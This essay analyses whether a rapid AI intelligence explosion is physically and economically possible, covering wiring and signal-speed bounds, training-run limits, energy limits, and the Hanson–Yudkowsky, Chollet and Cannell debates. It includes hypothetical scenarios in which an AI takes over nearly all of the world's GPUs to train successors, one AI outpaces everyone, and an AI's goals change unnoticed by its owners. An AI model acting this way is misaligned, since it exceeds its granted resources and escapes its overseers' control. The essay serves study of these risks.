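Stacking chips does not solve the problem of distance. Vitanyi proved that distance limits machines of any design in three dimensions, even if their wires have no thickness and can pass through one another.

The proof starts with *N* processors, each of volume 1, packed as tightly as possible into a ball of radius *R*, which grows as the cube root of *N*. A ball of half that radius has an eighth of the volume, so at least seven-eighths of the processors are more than *R*/2 from any given one. In a hypercube, a message can get from any processor to any other in at most log₂ *N* hops, so messages to distant processors must take some long hops. A hypercube looks the same from every processor, so shortening some wires by moving processors closer together lengthens others. Vitanyi concluded that the average wire length is at least 7*R*/(16 log₂ *N*).

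This comes to about 1.4 processor widths for a million processors, 9 for a billion and 70 for a trillion. The bound is weak for any machine that exists now, but it rises as processors are added. Some designs partly avoid it. In a network shaped like a branching tree, most wires can be short because most of them are near the tips, but a few near the root must still be long. Vitanyi remarked that even circuits that physically occupied more than three dimensions would not avoid the problem entirely.

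The very fast parallel solutions that put a problem in the class NC assume that messages arrive instantly. But Vitanyi notes that if the number of processors grows as *n*^*a*, where *n* is the problem's size, and all of them must contribute to the answer, the time must grow at least as fast as *n*^(*a*/3), because signals have to cross the machine.

*Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think* (Fisher, 1988) gives a lower bound on the time a *d*-dimensional machine needs to solve a problem with *I* inputs, *K* outputs and *T* operations. Up to a constant factor, the time is at least the largest of *I*^(1/*d*), *K*^(1/*d*) and *T*^(1/(*d*+1)). In time *t*, signals can reach only a region whose size grows as *t*^*d*, so all the inputs must fit within it. The processors in that region can perform about *t*^*d* operations per tick, or *t*^(*d*+1) over *t* ticks.

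Multiplying square tables of numbers (matrices) accounts for most of the work in training an AI system. If two matrices each had a million rows and columns and messages were instant, enough processors could multiply them in about 21 steps, one to multiply all the pairs and twenty to add up the results in a tree. In three dimensions, Fisher's rule raises this to roughly 30,000 steps for the standard method, which needs *n*³ multiplications for matrices with *n* rows. Stout (2024), in *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space*, showed that the fastest achievable time is of order *n*^(2/3), or about 10,000 steps here. By Fisher's rule, only a method that uses fewer operations than the standard one can reach this time. Better algorithms can therefore lower the limit that Fisher's rule sets for the number of operations, but not the limit set by the space the inputs take up.

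Bilardi and Preparata (1993), in *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, analysed how computers would have to be designed at the physical limits on signal speed and device size. They found that only designs in which each module is connected to its neighbours, such as a square grid, would keep scaling. Computers often cope with delay by giving a processor other work while it waits, but this also fails at the limits. The analysis is explicitly about these limits, which they expected technology to approach very gradually.

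These delays also slow a single large processor, so a sceptic can't simply add them to the case against parallel machines. Milani points out in *Efficient Execution of Sequential Instruction Streams by Physical Machines* that the time to fetch an item from memory must increase as the memory grows, since a bigger memory is on average further away. Suppose one processor works through a long row of memory cells. If ten processors share the row and each needs only its own tenth, every fetch is ten times shorter and all ten work at once, so the job could finish up to a hundred times sooner. Bilardi and Preparata (1995) proved in *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* that such speedups, greater than the number of processors, are possible when work stays close to its data.

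### Light compared with nerves

Light takes one microsecond to cross 300 metres, about the length of a large data centre. A 2-gigahertz processor completes 2,000 clock cycles in that time. If every step of a computation had to wait for a message from the far end of the building, the processors would be idle nearly all the time.

*New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics* argued in the early days of parallel computing that a supercomputer in a six-inch cube could not have a cycle shorter than about a nanosecond if a signal had to cross the cube in every cycle. Modern processors have shorter cycles because designers keep most communication local, so signals don't have to travel six inches in each cycle.

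Signal delays across the data centre are tiny compared with those in a brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light could cross the data centre 1,500 times. If light delay were the only limit, a mind spread over the whole building could run about a thousand times faster than a person, even if it had to send a message from end to end wherever a brain sends one from side to side.

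A millionfold speedup would be harder. The 1.5 milliseconds would become 1.5 nanoseconds, in which light travels 45 centimetres, so the machine would have to fit in about half a metre. Signal speed limits any machine, however it is wired, but the limit is much too loose to rule out a rapid intelligence explosion by itself.

Most delay in current machines comes from electronics rather than the distance signals travel. In the GPU clusters of 2024, a message between machines took about a microsecond, and combining results among eight GPUs in one box took about ten. Light travels three kilometres in ten microseconds, so the length of the box, less than a metre, explains very little of that delay.

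### Limits on training runs

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published the most detailed analysis of how these delays affect building AI systems. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) examines how large a training run could become on the GPUs of the time before the chips spent too long waiting for data. It measures size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a chip performs. The largest run up to then had used about 10²⁶ FLOP.

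Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called its parameters. The network processes a batch of text, and the computer works out which small changes to the parameters would improve its predictions, then makes them before starting the next batch. Within each batch, the data pass through the network's layers in order, and then the corrections pass back in reverse. So a training run includes a long series of steps that must happen one after another, however many chips share the work.

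Splitting the work also makes each chip less efficient. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it needs to fetch one byte from its main memory. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes *n*³ multiplications but moves only about 3*n*² numbers. When *n* is above roughly 900, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so the chip stays busy. Spreading the same matrices over more chips leaves each with a smaller piece, and when the pieces fall below that size, the arithmetic units wait for data. Larger batches would provide more work to share, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra text hardly improves each adjustment.

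Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the efficiency of a three-month training run on H100s begins to drop noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Buying more chips allows a larger run, at lower efficiency, up to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. At that size, the steps that must happen one after another take the full three months, so adding more chips doesn't help.

The second limit follows from assuming that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. A network with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 such multiplications in sequence for one adjustment, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months therefore allow at most about 2.2 billion adjustments. With batches of four million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, typically part of a word) and the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion parameters.

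The study was about the future size of models, but its formulas are also relevant to a rapid intelligence explosion. Both limits rise with the square of the time available, because a longer run allows a larger model as well as more text. Halving the time therefore cuts both limits to a quarter. If the study's other assumptions hold, the limits for shorter runs are as follows.

| Length of run | Largest efficient run (FLOP) | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
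|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| One week | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| One day | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| One hour | 4 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁴ |

A training run the size of the largest in 2024 would take six or seven days at good efficiency and need at least 180,000 H100s. With unlimited chips it would still take four and a half hours, and that pace would require about six million chips even at perfect efficiency. An AI that had to retrain itself from scratch at this scale, on a realistic stock of chips, could complete roughly one round a week, so ten rounds would take more than two months.

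This is the best physical argument against a rapid intelligence explosion using current methods, and it hardly depends on how the chips are wired. The study mostly ignored wiring and assumed that combining results takes no longer with more participants, so a real network would take longer than it estimated. But the argument has two large gaps. An AI might improve itself without full retraining, by adjusting its existing parameters or writing better software around them. It might also find a method that needs much less computation. By the same formula, a hundredfold saving would cut the minimum time tenfold.

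Erdil and Schneider-Joseph repeatedly emphasise that the thresholds are uncertain. They depend on the square of the ratio between batch size and number of layers, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported that useful batch sizes grow much faster than the study assumed. Under DeepSeek's rule, the upper limit of the efficient range rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Wider networks with fewer layers would also help, but hardly any research had measured how much performance they lose.

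Better hardware helps less. Cutting every delay to a tenth raises the efficient limit only to 10²⁹, and the study regards such a cut as perhaps the most possible without a fundamentally new technology. Making the connections between all the chips as fast as those within one box raises the limit to 4 × 10²⁹. Both changes together raise it to 5 × 10³¹, because each relieves a bottleneck that would otherwise limit the benefit of the other.

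Since 2024, Nvidia has begun selling racks in which 72 GPUs share the fast links that used to join eight. This eases the first limit but does not shorten the serial chain. In the same period, developers have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes long answers and learns from how good they are. The study did not cover this kind of training, and writing an answer is a serial task. At 100 tokens per second, a 100,000-token answer takes about 17 minutes, so a thousand rounds, each waiting for the last, would take more than 11 days. Developers can overlap the rounds to some extent, but the model then learns from answers that a slightly older version wrote.

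### Clock speed and thinking speed

Processors run through billions of clock cycles per second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, so people sometimes conclude that an AI would think millions of times faster than a person. One LessWrong essay described a hypothetical artificial cortex that would do a year of thinking every 30 seconds. The essay assumed special hardware in which each artificial synapse both stores and computes, so the whole network could advance with every clock cycle.

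A language model running on GPUs generates one token at a time because each token depends on the one before it. Each token requires a pass through all the layers. With the study's figures of 100 blocks and 9 microseconds per multiplication, one pass takes 1.8 milliseconds. A 2-gigahertz processor completes 3.6 million clock cycles in that time, and the model generates at most about 550 tokens per second.

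Memory often imposes a lower speed limit. For each token, the chips must read all the parameters the model uses. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a model that uses 100 billion one-byte parameters can write only about 33 tokens per second on one chip. Spread over eight chips, it could reach about 270 tokens per second.

Commercial services in 2025 typically generated between a few dozen and a few hundred tokens per second, and some on specialised chips exceeded 1,000. A person speaks about two or three words per second, so 550 tokens per second is roughly 150 times the speed of speech. This compares the speed of producing words rather than the speed of thinking, because an AI may need thousands of tokens for a step that an expert takes at a glance, or may solve in one pass a problem that takes a person an hour.

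An operator can also run fewer copies of a model, each at a higher speed. A chip that serves many conversations at once reads the parameters once for all of them, which is efficient but slows each conversation. One commenter on LessWrong cited a guess that future models would by default think about five times faster than people, and that anything from half to 20 times human speed would be unsurprising. On the same guess, letting total output fall to a fifth would make each copy 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed.

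A sceptical reply applies this to two million H100s, roughly the number expected to ship in 2024. If 43 chips did the work of one person, the whole stock would equal about 46,500 people. At maximum speed, the same chips would run only 74 workers, each thinking 125 times as fast as a person. The figure of 43 is a rough guess about the brain, and better software could lower it a great deal. Still, the example shows that an AI company can't have the largest possible workforce and the fastest possible workers on the same chips.

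Fast workers would help most with tasks that require a long chain of thought. A year of human reasoning at 125 times the speed takes about three days, so serial thinking doesn't rule out a takeoff within months, and perhaps not even one within weeks. But the other computers these workers rely on wouldn't speed up with them. According to the essay about the artificial cortex, a 30-second wait for a program to compile would feel like nearly a year to a mind running a million times faster than a person. To an AI researcher thinking 125 times faster, a one-week training run would feel like almost two and a half years.

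### Heat and the Landauer limit

Conventional chips turn electricity into heat with every operation. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. This physical minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

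The limit applies to erasing information, not to all computing. When an ordinary circuit adds two numbers and keeps only the sum, nobody can recover the original numbers, and the lost information must leave as heat. Reversible computers could in principle avoid this by keeping enough information to run backwards, but the limit holds for conventional hardware however it is wired.

This limit is also very far away. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated how much more efficient chips could become. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, which they rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They put current chips at about 10¹³, so efficiency could rise about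 three-million-fold. They also cited an Epoch estimate that the present way of making chips allows only about a 200-fold gain.

A data centre that draws one gigawatt could do about 10²² FLOP per second at today's efficiency, so 10²⁸ FLOP would take it 12 days. At the Landauer limit, the same work would need only as much energy as the data centre draws in a third of a second. The efficiency of the chips already installed therefore restricts a takeoff long before the Landauer limit matters, because an AI can't raise that efficiency much without new hardware.

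### How far each kind of progress could go

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for software and for chip production, expressed as increases in "effective compute", which, like Ord's measure of AI labour, is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. They also set aside regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of progress | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹³-fold, possibly more |
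| Chip technology | About 10²-fold with present methods, about 10⁶-fold near the Landauer limit |
| Chip production | About 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth, and a further 10⁹-fold with all the sun's output |

AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and this share might rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures by about 3,000 times. Multiplying the two gives a possible 300,000-fold increase in production, none of which is available to an AI in its first weeks.

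The software estimate matters most for foom, and it is the least secure of the three. It starts with a guess that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning. GPT-6, unreleased at the time, would need 10²⁹ FLOP if the jump from GPT-4 matched the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation was as useful in the model as in the brain, the brain would learn 100,000 times more efficiently, so software could improve at least that much. Better learning material and better algorithms than evolution found might multiply that by another 10⁴ to 10¹². The resulting range is 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, and the table uses the midpoint, 10¹³.

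Every step of that calculation is open to doubt. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note and say they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions. A single GPU operation may not correspond to anything in a brain. Evolution also did a great deal of work before any individual brain began to learn, and the calculation doesn't count that work. But even if the estimate is too high by a factor of a million, software could still become ten million times more efficient. This is a serious problem for Benthall's argument that algorithms have little room left to improve.

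If the brain is a fair guide, the limits on training also become much looser. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the study's formula gives a minimum training time of about half an hour with unlimited chips. But the formula may not apply to a method that learns as efficiently as a brain, because such a method might need many more steps in sequence.

Having a lot of room for improvement also doesn't determine how quickly an AI could improve. A 10¹³-fold gain in software efficiency would take 13 years if efficiency rose tenfold every year, or three months if it rose tenfold every week.

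## Comparisons with brains, evolution and economic history

Physical limits are too loose to determine how fast an AI could improve itself, and nobody has seen a machine go from human level to far beyond it. People on both sides have therefore argued from processes they can observe, such as the evolution of human brains, the growth of the world economy and the progress of computer chips. These comparisons don't depend on how processors are wired, so any limit they revealed would apply whatever the wiring. But a comparison only helps if an AI that does AI research resembles the process it is compared to.

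### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated foom on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person at Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Hanson, an economist, began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It would use its tools to improve its tools, and keep the improvements secret, until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

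The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools don't seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a mouse makes a programmer a little quicker but doesn't improve the programmer's brain.

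Hanson's positive case came from economic history. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes his summary, which describes long periods of steady growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. The jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From this pattern Hanson inferred that the next transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month, compared with about every fifteen years now. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast of his, in which the transition takes roughly a decade and the economy then doubles every few months or faster.

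So Hanson objects to the idea that one project could leave everyone else behind, but his analogy doesn't support a slow future. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of such a "local" explosion, in which a small team starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and makes one big innovation in its AI's architecture. Hanson thought new methods now spread too easily for this. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread to many groups, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

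Yudkowsky replied that AI programs in 2008 shared almost nothing they had learned, because their designs were so different. He argued that an AI could improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to an AI built another way, so the gains would stay with the first system. This reply is much less convincing now that the leading developers build fairly similar systems and methods pass between them through papers and staff. An AI project could still keep its best discoveries to itself, but it would lose what it might learn from others in exchange.

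In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson also argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks. This requires thousands of good components, so there is no single place to improve it. He suggested that someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Large language models are evidence against part of this argument, since training one network on a lot of text improved its performance at translation, programming and many other tasks together. But the progress has still come from many teams and a huge investment, as Hanson would expect.

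In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson put the probability of a foom scenario at "much less than one percent". He argued that the scenario requires a technical advance that is very large, improves abilities broadly, and stays secret inside one project for long, and that each of these is rare. The scenario also includes an AI whose goals change radically without its owners noticing, so his estimate doesn't apply to fast improvement alone.

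### Trends and their causes

Yudkowsky compares the dispute to one in economics. Before the 1970s, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the American central bank tried to exploit this pattern by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the pattern changed. The economist Robert Lucas argued that a trend is a safe guide to a new policy only if its underlying causes stay the same. Yudkowsky makes the same kind of objection to extending old growth curves, because they all date from a time when human brains did the research.

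Yudkowsky's illustration uses computer chips. Suppose that chip speeds double every 18 months while researchers think at a constant rate. If the researchers run on the chips, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9, the third 4.5, and so on. The total is 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 36 months, after which speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky didn't believe that number; he meant only that faster researchers should beat the old trend. By 2013 he no longer expected faster chips to play much part in an intelligence explosion, because factories are too slow.

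Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar projects. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering last year than by imagining this year's trips in detail. The method works well when the new case resembles the old ones, but people disagree about which past cases resemble AI. Hanson chose farming and industry, one online critic chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", none of which has yet come true, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law.

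Hanson also tried to check Yudkowsky's causal account against history. In posts the two later collected, Yudkowsky had written that history speeds up when something changes the process that produces improvements, as sex did for evolution and science did for people. Hanson answered that the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar amounts. He doubted that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky said Hanson was reading too much into his remarks. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect the next such change to cause an acceleration if earlier ones hadn't caused the past accelerations. The question is fair, because without support from the historical record, Yudkowsky's prediction depends on a model whose quantities nobody has measured.

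Yudkowsky conceded the related problem that the same history fits several explanations. Moore's law could show that chips improve with time, with investment, or with the amount of thinking engineers do. These explanations lead to very different predictions about a future in which the engineers are computers.

A single counterexample from the past can refute a general claim. For example, the growth of the world economy refutes the claim that no feedback loop ever grows exponentially. Comparisons with the past can also suggest causes to look for. But we can use them to predict how fast a new kind of system will improve only if the same causes set the speed in both cases.

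### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's best-known comparison is between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large, and humans have been to the Moon. He argues that if each improvement in intelligence always required exponentially more hardware, a fourfold increase should have achieved very little.

Yudkowsky supported this with two observations about evolution. First, *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million to evolve into modern humans, so the later improvements don't seem to have been much harder to find. Second, the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better mental abilities had quickly stopped being useful, each gain in efficiency would have led to a smaller brain, but brains grew. An AI would face the same returns to improvement, but it would improve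 using its own ability instead of the steady pressure of natural selection, so Yudkowsky expected it either to stall or to improve explosively.

One objection is that much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from language. Humans are more numerous, and they pass on what they learn. The change from hardly sharing knowledge to sharing it can happen only once in a species, so an AI may have no comparable jump left to make. Yudkowsky replied that a species as young as ours is unlikely to be 99% of the way past every important threshold. An AI that could copy skills directly between minds might cross a further threshold. That is plausible, but neither side can measure how much gain is left.

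People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so better brains didn't quickly produce great power by themselves. An AI would have an advantage over those early humans because it would start with most of what people have written down.

Even if the returns to intelligence are as high as Yudkowsky thinks, the comparison with human evolution doesn't show that the gains would come quickly. His own example of the first nuclear reactor, built by Enrico Fermi in 1942, illustrates the difference. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks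 an AI could reinvest its gains promptly, by rewriting its code or renting computers. Human evolution provides no evidence about how long reinvestment would take, because it took millions of years and did not involve apes redesigning their own brains.

### More thinkers or faster thinkers

An AI with spare computing power could run more copies of itself, run them faster, make them larger or improve their design. Yudkowsky expected more copies to help least and better design to help most, with speed and size in between.

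He prefers speed to numbers because of serial depth, which also limits parallel computers. Ten slow workers can't always replace one fast worker, even though the fast worker could do all their jobs in turn. Nobody could have invented the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity. Similarly, Intel had not produced new chips twice as quickly by hiring twice as many researchers, presumably because its next discoveries depended on the current ones.

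Computers can fit very long chains of events into a short time. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10¹² remarks. A processor from 2013 performs about 10¹⁴ steps in a day. This comparison overstates the processor's advantage, because a step such as multiplying two numbers is much simpler than replying to somebody.

Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World" as evidence that human brains combine badly, because they can only communicate through speech and writing. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. But he was also much better at chess than most of his opponents, so the game doesn't separate the effect of skill from the effect of numbers. According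 to a note added to the paper, Kasparov was reading his opponents' forum during the game, which weakens the evidence further.

The argument is a problem for anyone who expects a data centre full of AI researchers to produce a rapid intelligence explosion. If discoveries must be made one after another, a million copies may not make them much faster than a thousand. Yudkowsky himself thought that science had progressed at a roughly constant rate since 1930, though the number of scientists had grown vastly. Perhaps the problems were getting harder, or research was inherently serial. Either would slow AIs down too. He preferred to blame human institutions, which an AI wouldn't share, but he admitted that the sociology of science was not really his field.

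Fast thinkers would also have to wait for their instruments. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would wait just as long for telescope time. Yudkowsky pointed out that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that most fields are limited more by thinking than by equipment. AI research may be an exception, because a training run can continue overnight.

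### The same gain from every doubling

An essay on LessWrong defended almost the opposite view of returns, proposing as a general rule that every doubling of resources adds roughly the same amount of ability. Its author had once added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga computer and, about twenty years later, 2,048 megabytes to a Dell. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger but felt about as useful, because each had doubled the computer's memory.

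The essay supports the rule with a wide range of examples. Each doubling of computing power adds a similar number of points to a chess program's rating. Animals with more complex behaviour tend to have many times more neurons, from hundreds in a worm to billions in some vertebrates. Even the atomic bomb partly fits, because it had about a million times the energy density of chemical explosives, but the attack on Hiroshima killed about as many people as the firebombing of Tokyo. Building the first bombs also cost $2 billion and required 130,000 workers.

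If ability grows only as the logarithm of effort, an AI can gain very little by adding its ability to its effort. For example, an effort of one million produces an ability of 13.8, using the natural logarithm. Adding 13.8 to the effort then raises the ability by only 0.000014.

That calculation assumes that one unit of ability is worth one unit of effort, which needn't be true. Suppose instead that each extra unit of ability makes research three times as productive. Tripling effort is about 1.6 doublings, so it adds 1.6 units of ability, and the next round adds about 2.5. An explosion is therefore possible even if each doubling of effort brings the same gain, depending on how much each unit of ability helps with the next improvement.

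How fast progress appears also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are defined so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, ignoring draws. If each doubling adds 70 points, it multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The same growth is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and nobody knows which scale better reflects an AI's ability to do research.

A commenter objected that better algorithms can break the pattern altogether. In 1977 mathematicians published a 129-digit number as a challenge, and estimates suggested that factoring it would take an extremely long time. A team factored it in 1994, largely because of better methods. This is a good counterexample for one narrow problem, although people took 17 years to solve it.

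The author accepted that humans were an exception to the rule and offered an explanation. Chimpanzees were already excellent at seeing, moving and dealing with one another, and lacked only the ability to use symbols. Adding that ability made the others far more useful. AI could make a similar jump only if researchers neglected something essential for a long time while everything else improved, and the author saw no sign that they had.

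### Chollet and the surroundings of a mind

In a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that a mind is only one part of a larger system. He wrote that people with very high IQs don't take over the world, and that a clever person 10,000 years ago could not have done much science. In his view, civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, produces new technology, so a single AI could not build a better AI by itself any more than a single person can. He added that feedback loops are everywhere, including in factories, armies and investments, and that other parts of the system always hold them back.

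*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers the essay passage by passage. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI replied that most of those problems are pure noise, unlike the real world. Somebody who has seen a coin land heads 150 times and tails 75 times should expect heads about two-thirds of the time. Predicting from past frequency works for a coin with any fixed bias, and a person can also spot patterns that this rule misses, such as alternating heads and tails. So one method can be more general than another in the real world, which is all that Chollet's opponents need to show.

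The argument from clever people is also weak. People all have roughly the same kind of brain, and even Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's. Judging what machines could do from the cleverest people is like judging what humans can do from the best chimpanzee. *AlphaGo Zero*, a forerunner of *AlphaZero* that also taught itself Go, took three days to surpass what humans had worked out over centuries.

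But Go is an unusually easy case. A program can simulate the game perfectly and play millions of games against itself, whereas an AI researcher has to wait for a real experiment to learn whether an idea works. Chollet's claim that other parts of the system slow the loop down is easier to defend, and MIRI partly accepts it. In response to his claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, MIRI imagines researchers who think 1,000 times faster and guesses that AI research might then go only 50 times faster.

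By that guess, a year's progress would take about a week. Amdahl's formula then implies that faster thinking can speed up all but about 2% of research time. If the remaining share were 20%, progress would be only five times faster, and a year's work would take ten weeks. The speed of progress therefore depends on the size of this share, which neither Chollet nor MIRI measured.

Chollet claimed that scientific progress is linear even though society keeps investing more in it. In its reply, MIRI broadly agreed about recent history but, like Yudkowsky, blamed human bureaucracy. Chollet also claimed that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, and MIRI answered this better by pointing out that the world economy has done so. The reply refutes Chollet's claim that an explosion is impossible. It doesn't show that an explosion would take only days, but MIRI explicitly set out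 only to test his arguments.

### Cannell's argument from efficiency

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neural networks and GPU programming, gave a more technical version of the comparison with brains. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* concludes that a rapid intelligence explosion is "possible but unlikely". An AI needs more computing power, better hardware or better software to become much more capable, and Cannell tried to show that none of these could improve a thousandfold or more in a few days.

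Cannell started from an efficiency frontier. A design is on the frontier if nobody can improve one thing, such as its speed, without making something else worse. New technologies start far from the frontier and improve quickly, then improve more slowly as they approach it. Cannell's favourite example is video games. Each new generation of hardware allowed better games, and programmers needed only a few years to find out what it could do. No programmer, however clever, will get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari.

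Cannell argued that brains are already near this frontier for machines built from similar materials, so the amount of computation they use is a reasonable guide to how much an AI needs. He estimated that a brain performs the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations over about 32 years of learning. Allowing for differences between brains and GPUs, he expected a human-level AI to need 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

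To improve itself, an AI would have to design and train a successor, and Cannell assumed that each new level of ability would need about ten times as much computation as the last. When he wrote, fewer than a million high-end GPUs existed, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If human level took 10²⁶ FLOP, all of these chips together would need about 12 days to train the next level. If it took only 10²⁴, they could train the first level above human in three hours and the second in just over a day. Cannell thought they might reach a third within a week, but by his figures the third alone would take about 12 days.

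These times assume that the AI controls nearly every high-end GPU in the world. Cannell guessed that only about 10% were available to rent at any time, and renting them all would have cost more than $1 million an hour. Training would also have to work well across data centres on different continents. Otherwise, the useful computing power would fall by a factor of 10 to 100, and each round would take that much longer.

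The hardware part of the argument gets weaker as chips accumulate. The roughly two million H100s expected in 2024 were more than twice Cannell's figure for the entire stock. He anticipated this, replying that the rest of the world would also become more capable, which would make it harder for one AI to get ahead. That is a good reply to the fear that an AI will overpower everyone else, but it has no bearing on how quickly the AI can train a successor.

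The first dispute about Cannell's case concerned thermodynamics. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows, and the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil had challenged Cannell's account of efficiency. Cannell answered that a brain uses about 10 watts for 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. A million times less energy would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he considered too little for reliable computing on conventional hardware. But the Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.018 electronvolts per erased bit, so one electronvolt is enough to erase dozens of bits. His bound is higher because it includes the energy needed to make the operation reliable, and people can reasonably disagree about how much that takes.

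Foom would have to run on existing chips, however efficient they are, so this dispute matters much less to it than the amount of argument suggests. Cannell's case against foom therefore depends on his claim that nobody will suddenly find a software method thousands of times better. He argued that evolution searched for good designs for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in several distant lineages, and that researchers later rediscovered the same solution in neural networks.

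But evolution can only reach designs through a series of small changes, each of which has to be useful. MIRI notes that natural selection never gave animals wheels or steel bones, though human engineers use both wheels and steel. Evolution may have missed good ways of thinking for the same reason.

Differences between minds are another difficulty for Cannell's argument. Einstein's brain used about as much energy as anyone else's, yet he accomplished far more in physics than almost everyone. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the gap in what the two species can achieve is much larger. Even if Cannell is right about how much computation a human-level mind needs, small changes in design may have very large effects. He assumes that each level takes ten times more computation, which limits how many levels an AI could climb in a week but not how much more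 capable each level would make it.

One commenter expected software to become between ten and a thousand times more efficient. That would be a modest gain by the standards of computing history, but it would greatly change Cannell's calculation. If the AI found such an improvement early and could still use all the chips, the 12-day training run would take between about 17 minutes and 28 hours. If finding it took three years of experiments, training runs would eventually be just as short, but there would be no foom. Cannell's argument is good evidence that an AI couldn't become vastly more capable in a week through more computing power alone. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden improvement in software, because he infers that this won't happen mostly from the smoothness of past progress.

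### A brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches how AI might come to work like the brain, also argues from the brain but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the undiscovered core of intelligence as the learning method of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome. Byrnes argues that large language models lack this method and so can't found companies or invent sciences without help.

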